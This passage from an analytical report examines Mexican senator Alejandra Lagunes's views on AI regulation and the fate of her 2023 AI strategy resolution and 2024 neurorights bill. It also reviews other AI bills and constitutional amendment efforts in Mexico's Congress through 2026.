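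The order of the steps is less clear. In October 2023 she put connectivity, education and the rule of law before regulation. Six weeks later she said that Mexico urgently needed to regulate AI in the Constitution. She said almost all of the 16 other AI bills her team was analysing would change the criminal code or create new crimes, and she thought existing laws could absorb such proposals. The two statements are consistent if she meant that Congress should first gain the power to legislate on AI and use it later. But taken literally, the October list would delay a law for many years, since no government is close to guaranteeing all three. She was more likely listing priorities than setting conditions.

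Lagunes was much clearer about the National Development Plan. In the August 2024 speech she said that things start to happen once a policy is in the plan, because it gains political priority, reaches across ministries and gets money. She thought AI belonged there because it would transform every sector and change the relationship between government and citizens. In January she had told Context that ANIA's policy paper "will be added" to the plan, although the decision was not hers. The Diario Oficial de la Federación's *Plan Nacional de Desarrollo 2025-2030* (2025) has a cross-cutting theme on public innovation for national technological development. The theme's title covers the field she cared about but does not mention AI.

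### Would regulation hold back innovation?

Lagunes told Context that regulating out of fear could halt innovation and make Mexico miss its chance to catch up with the big technology developers of the global North. She wanted a strategy that would turn Mexicans from consumers of AI into developers of it.

Others had debated this at ANIA's discussions on innovation and industry. Senator Gustavo Madero asked how much control over AI tools the government should have and how much should be left to private companies, and said he leaned towards leaving it to companies, Vocero reported. He did not oppose all regulation, and had said that July that there was still time to regulate and steer AI. Raúl Echeberría, head of the Latin American Internet Association, an industry group, made a related complaint at the August 2024 awards where Lagunes spoke. He said that Latin American legislatures were considering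 more than 300 bills that took a regulatory approach, while people in the region talked less about using AI for development.

Daniel Soler de la Prada, president of the Organización de Voces Unidas, gave the most direct reply at the innovation discussions. According to Vocero, he said that regulation would not stop innovation but would make it viable, including as a business, and that people harmed by AI systems should be able to obtain redress. In that report, he offered no evidence for the business claim.

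José Luis Hernández, who founded an AI company, offered some support from experience. He said that starting the firm in Mexico was very complicated because notaries didn't understand what it did, the tax authority had no category for it and the economy ministry didn't know where it belonged. Clear official definitions would help a founder like him, but mandatory testing or record-keeping would cost him money and could burden a small Mexican firm more than a large foreign one. The effect on such firms therefore depends on the rule, and Lagunes never described hers in enough detail in these debates for anyone to estimate its cost.

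### Advanced AI

Lagunes came closest to calling for a pause in AI development at a webinar on ethics and AI on 19 July 2023. She said that machines could already assess human intelligence, and asked what decisions they would make in the near future if they were going to start thinking like us. According to Vocero, she said it was necessary to "hacer un alto" (stop for a moment) to build ethics into the technology's development. She did not say which developers should stop, for how long or who would make them, and the Spanish phrase can simply mean taking time to reflect.

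Two weeks later, at the Senate forum on the readiness assessment, she cited UN Secretary-General António Guterres on threats from AI that might be hard to control. She added that AI's own creators said it could end society as we know it, but that it might also solve crises that people had failed to solve, Vocero reported. She did not say how likely she thought these dangers were. Senator Héctor Vasconcelos used the strongest language that day, calling AI a danger to the continuity of civilisation. Senator Jorge Carlos Ramírez Marín stressed that AI still depended on data from people, which left humans wholly responsible for it.

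In August 2024 Lagunes compared AI to cloning, biological weapons and nuclear weapons. She argued that all of them raise an ethical dilemma, in which people have to ask how far they want to go as well as how far they can. She did not claim that AI could help someone build biological or nuclear weapons.

Lagunes does not appear to have publicly stated her own view on humans losing control of AI, on its use to cause a catastrophe, or on halting the development of more powerful systems. She did ask for human supervision, but she raised it alongside data quality and discrimination, which suggests that she had ordinary automated decisions in mind. Her proposals do not include testing the most capable models for dangerous abilities or limiting their training. Mexico mostly uses AI developed elsewhere, and a Mexican law would have had little power over the laboratories that train those models.

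### Has her emphasis changed?

There is little evidence of Lagunes's views on AI risks and governance since she left the Senate. On 28 May 2025 she took part in a keynote session on AI's impact on innovation, investment and industry connectivity at M360 LATAM, a mobile industry conference. The session's title is about growth, but organisers usually choose such titles to suit their audience, so it is weak evidence of what she thinks.

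In an undated report, Milenio summarises another of her appearances as a call for AI to become a transformative tool that helps solve the great crises, and to be included in the National Development Plan. She was making both points in 2023. Her position had changed more clearly before ANIA existed. Her reported remarks to the technology industry in 2017 were about growth. By 2023 she was still promising growth, but she had added ethics and a list of harms that the state should prevent.

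## What did she put before the Senate, and what became of it?

In her last 15 months as a senator, Lagunes put forward a non-binding resolution on AI strategy (May 2023) and a 200-page bill on neurorights (July 2024). In between, senators from several parties proposed amending Article 73 so that Congress could legislate on AI, and she may have been one of them. None of this appears to have led to a law. Congress has received many more AI bills since, but there is no sign that it had passed one or added AI to Article 73 by early December 2026.

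### The May 2023 resolution

On 30 May 2023, Lagunes put her resolution to the Permanent Commission, the 37 legislators who act for Congress during its recess. In the resolution, she asked the digital strategy office and a federal committee on information technology and security to report on the state of the 2018 strategy and update it where necessary.

Much of her argument came from a study of the American labour market. In March 2023, Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock estimated what share of the tasks in each occupation language models such as GPT-4 could speed up. They counted a task as exposed if a model could at least halve the time it took without lowering the quality. They estimated that about 80% of US workers could have at least 10% of their tasks affected, and about 19% could have at least half affected. Exposure was higher in well-paid jobs and jobs that involve writing or programming,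 and lower in farming, mining and manufacturing.

Lagunes attributed the study to the University of Pennsylvania, but only one of the four authors worked there. The other three had ties to OpenAI, which makes GPT-4. She also said that up to 49% of workers could have half or more of their tasks exposed, without explaining why this differed from the 19%. The two figures come from different measures in the study. The measure that gives 49% fully counts tasks that would need extra software built around a language model, while the one that gives 19% counts them at half weight. Neither figure is a forecast of job losses, and the 19% is unrelated to the consultants' 2018 estimate for Mexico.

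These numbers are a poor guide to Mexico, where farming and manufacturing employ a larger share of workers than in the United States. But they support her narrower point that a strategy from March 2018 needed updating, because it was written before chatbots could do this kind of work.

Her account of what Mexico had done since 2018 is unreliable. She listed four "legislative advances", only two of which are laws:

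- **The law on citizens' trust.** Lagunes wrote that this law created a National Committee on Ethics and Emerging Technologies. It did no such thing. The law, published in January 2020, set up a register of people and businesses that undertake to follow the rules and face fewer inspections in return.
- **The private-sector data law.** The text dates it to 2020, but its own footnote gives the correct year, 2010.
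- **A national AI strategy of 2018.** This seems to be the 2018 strategy again, listed as one of its own results.
- **A national AI laboratory opened in 2021.** The footnote refers to a Microsoft AI laboratory with a web address at UNAM.

The first error is the most serious, because a legislator who trusted the text would think Mexico already had an ethics body for AI. But the mistakes don't undermine her conclusion that the early studies and strategies had never become a government-wide policy, since Mexico had done even less than she thought.

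It is unclear whether the Permanent Commission approved the resolution. If it did, the request had no visible effect, since UNESCO found in 2024 that Mexico still had no current strategy.

### Did Congress need a new power?

A more ambitious proposal followed four months later. Senators from different parties wanted to amend Article 73 to let Congress legislate on AI, cybersecurity and neurorights, according to MVS Noticias' *Senadores impulsan iniciativa sobre inteligencia artificial, ciberseguridad y 'neuroderechos'* (2023). The report names Eduardo Ramírez Aguilar of the governing Morena party, Xóchitl Gálvez of the PAN, Beatriz Paredes of the PRI and Emilio Álvarez Icaza of the small, independent Grupo Plural.

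It does not name Lagunes or anyone else from the PVEM, but it gives the four only as examples, so this doesn't rule her out. One good clue that she was involved is that the proposal cited American research on how AI could affect wages, employment and "the skills required in jobs", in nearly the same words as her May resolution. The drafters probably worked from her text, or she helped to write theirs, but the similarity doesn't prove that she signed the proposal.

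State and municipal authorities run many of the schools, hospitals and police forces that use AI. The main argument for an amendment is that a general law giving these authorities duties could be challenged in court unless Congress had an express power to pass it. Congress would still have to pass a law afterwards, because the amendment would not regulate anything by itself.

Senator Gustavo Madero Muñoz took the quicker route of basing an AI law on powers that Congress already had. He proposed the *Ley que Regula el Uso de la Inteligencia Artificial* on 27 November 2023, relying on the part of Article 73 that covers commerce and on a clause that lets Congress pass laws needed to carry out its other powers. He also cited constitutional rights to privacy and non-discrimination.

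His bill had only 22 articles. It would have prohibited five uses of AI:

- subliminal techniques that harm users physically or psychologically
- systems that exploit people's age or disability to change their behaviour
- systems that discriminate or produce stereotypes
- real-time biometric identification in public places, with exceptions for finding victims or offenders and for national security
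- altered images, audio or video presented as real

Developers would also have had to put people's safety first, and systems would have had to show users when AI helped produce a result and which sources it used. The last requirement would be hard for current language models to meet, because their answers usually can't be traced to particular training documents.

Enforcement was the bill's weakest part. Madero assigned it to the national copyright institute, which specializes in authors' rights and has no obvious expertise in facial recognition or psychological manipulation. The institute could act only after a complaint from someone with an interest in the case. The maximum fine was 2,000 of the units that Mexican law uses to set penalties, or about 207,000 pesos in 2023, a trivial sum for a large technology company. The bill does not appear to have become law.

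Madero's approach suits rules for companies that sell AI, but it is a weaker basis for giving duties to state governments. Lagunes did not strictly follow the opposing approach. Her 2024 neurorights bill was a general law, yet she based it on Article 1, which protects human rights, and on the existing wording of Article 73, section XVII, which covers telecommunications and information technology. Those provisions are a weak basis for rules on hospitals, courts and sport, although the bill also amended existing laws in some of those fields.

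### The neurorights bill

The bill Lagunes presented on 17 July 2024, *Ley General de Neuroderechos y Neurotecnologías* (Lagunes Soto Ruíz, 2024), contained a new general law of 92 articles and changes to more than 30 other laws. She drew on a 2021 article by Rafael Yuste, Jared Genser and Stephanie Herrmann that proposed five neurorights, and on a model law that the Latin American and Caribbean Parliament approved in 2022. She also pointed to Chile, which in 2021 became the first country to add neurorights protections to its constitution.

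The bill gave people the right to decide whether anyone may record or alter their brain activity. Consent had to be informed, written and renewable, and people could withdraw it at any time. They could have their neural data deleted, with some exceptions, and claim compensation for harm. Employers could not make a brain implant a condition of a job, and nobody could use neural data to make automated decisions about a person. The bill also prohibited using neurotechnology for mass surveillance or to enhance soldiers.

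Companies would have had to get each device certified before selling it, enter it in a national register and undergo regular audits. People applying the technology would have needed training and authorisation. Cybersecurity rules would have required companies to use encryption and report any breach within 72 hours of confirming it, so a company that was slow to confirm a breach could have delayed telling its customers. These rules covered only neurotechnology and would not have given Mexico the general cybersecurity law it lacked.

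Five of the bill's articles dealt with AI, which it defined in almost the same words as the OECD. Anyone combining AI with neurotechnology would have had to get users' consent first, check the algorithms regularly for discriminatory bias, and give the regulator information about the algorithms and data sources. The regulator would have published its periodic evaluations. These rules were more specific than the ethical principles Lagunes set out in her speeches, because they specified who had to disclose information and to whom. They applied only to AI connected to neurotechnology, so they would not normally have covered a bank's loan algorithm or an ordinary chatbot.

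The definition of neurotechnology, however, was far too broad. It covered any technology or procedure that directly or indirectly assesses or modifies the anatomy or physiology of a person or animal. Read literally, that includes thermometers and hip replacements. Since the bill prohibited the sale and use of uncertified neurotechnology, much of ordinary medicine could have needed certification. Limiting the definition to the nervous system would have fixed this.

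The proposed regulator also looked too weak for its duties. The Commission on Neuroethics and Neurorights was to be an advisory and coordinating body under the president, made up mainly of senior officials from ministries and other public bodies. It had to meet only four times a year, yet it was responsible for certification criteria, registers, audits and approving police and military uses. The bill gave a seat to INAI, which has since been abolished, so the commission would now have to be redesigned. In March 2025, Congress also replaced both of the main data protection laws that the bill would have amended.

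The criminal penalties were severe:

| Offence | Prison term |
|---|---|
| Intervening in someone's brain without consent and causing harm | 6 to 10 years |
| Damaging a neural prosthesis in order to injure someone | 3 to 5 years |
| Inferring someone's mental states from brain data without consent | 3 to 5 years |
| Manipulating someone's brain activity to their detriment | 7 to 12 years |

The bill increased prison terms by half if the offender was a public servant or a health worker who abused that position, or if the victim was a child, an older person or a member of a vulnerable group. It also created an offence of erasing or implanting memories for unlawful purposes, but set no prison term for it. Article 14 of the Constitution forbids courts from imposing a criminal penalty unless the law sets it for that exact offence, so that provision of the bill would probably have been unenforceable.

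The sections on weapons contradicted each other too. The new law defined "neuroweapons" as weapons controlled by brain activity, while the amended firearms law listed microwave weapons, sound devices and low-intensity lasers, which need no brain control. Another article prohibited police from using neurotechnology to neutralise people, but a change to the law on the use of force added approved neurotechnologies to a list of police weapons with irritant sprays and water hoses.

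The bill needed a lot of work in committee, but Lagunes presented it during a recess, six weeks before the legislature closed, and she would not be in the next Senate to defend it. It is unclear whether any committee reported on it, and no general law on neurorights appears to have followed.

### The bills of 2025 and 2026

Rolando Zapata Bello chairs the AI commission of the Senate that opened in September 2024. While it worked on a draft law, members of Congress kept presenting bills of their own:

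- **April 2025:** Gabriela Jiménez Godoy and other Morena deputies proposed a federal law on the ethical, sovereign and inclusive development of AI, listed in the Gaceta Parlamentaria (2025), the lower house's official gazette.
- **September 2025:** the Gaceta Parlamentaria (2025) carried a bill to amend section XVII of Article 73 so that Congress could legislate on AI and connected technology.
- **December 2025:** Guerra Mena (2025), in *Ley General para el Uso y Control de la Inteligencia Artificial*, proposed a general law for the public and private sectors. She is a senator for the PVEM, Lagunes's former group.
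- **February 2026:** Ruiz (2026), a Morena senator, proposed a national AI law.
- **March 2026:** the Gaceta Parlamentaria (2026) listed another bill to amend Article 73 on AI.

PAN senator Sanmiguel Sánchez also proposed amending section XVII during this legislature. These repeated attempts suggest that legislators still doubted that the existing wording on information technology was enough.

The other bills' titles reflect the same uncertainty. In Mexico, a federal law normally governs matters that belong to the federation, while a national law sets uniform rules for the whole country. Legislators had proposed both kinds for AI within a year, as well as a general law, so they had not agreed on what kind of law Mexico needed or what it should contain.

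Article 73 is not especially hard to amend when the governing coalition wants to do it. On 9 September 2025, the date of the gazette containing the first of those AI amendments, the lower house voted 474 to 0 to amend another part of the article to address extortion, according to the Senado de la República's *Dictamen de las Comisiones Unidas de Puntos Constitucionales* (2025). A committee had approved that change only five weeks earlier. The judicial reform of 2024 moved even faster. One state congress approved it on 12 September, and it was officially published three days later, according to a list kept by CIPES (2026), a parliamentary research centre.

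In 2023, supporters of an AI amendment needed opposition votes to reach the two-thirds majority required to change the Constitution. Since September 2024, Morena and its allies, including the PVEM, have had enough votes on their own. Other priorities, or disagreement within the coalition, therefore explain the lack of an AI amendment since then better than the two-thirds rule does.

The Senate AI commission's work led to a legislative proposal in spring 2026, after ten months of consultation. In an undated report, Vocero describes deputies and senators inviting Mexican and foreign specialists to working sessions on algorithmic bias, automated decisions and cybersecurity. Congress was still working towards a general AI law in late September 2026. Mendoza Becerril and Silva López had earlier written in *Análisis de la propuesta de la Ley para la Regulación Ética* that Mexico's ethical framework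 for AI existed only in bills, and that still seems to be true of legislation. The Chapultepec Principles set out ethical standards for AI but, as a statement of principles, do not create a regulator or penalties.

### How much came from Lagunes?

The September 2023 amendment shared wording about jobs with her resolution, which is the clearest sign of her influence on another proposal. The best-documented link to the later bills is that ANIA delivered its case study to the Senate AI commission in April 2025. This shows that the commission received ANIA's ideas, but not that it used them.

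Some of the later proposals resemble the 2024 agenda. The Senate proposal described by El Cronista would make schools teach neurorights, cybersecurity and digital governance. It would also offer tax breaks, credit and guarantee funds for AI projects, and help small firms adopt the technology. ANIA had supported neurorights and innovation, but so had many others. The regional model law on neurorights is older than ANIA, and Ruiz mentions that other countries had put regulatory sandboxes in their AI strategies. Legislators could have written similar proposals without reading the agenda.

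Lagunes's own neurorights bill has the strongest connection to ANIA, which had a technical subgroup on neurorights. But the bill departed from the agenda's principle that duties should grow with risk. It added safeguards for some uses, but required certification for everything from brain implants to gaming headsets.

The new federal digital agency (ATDT) is weaker evidence of ANIA's influence. ANIA had recommended a digital agency, but President Claudia Sheinbaum had already created one in 2019 as head of Mexico City's government, and José Merino, who ran it, went on to lead the federal one. Sheinbaum's experience in the capital explains the ATDT better than ANIA's advice does.
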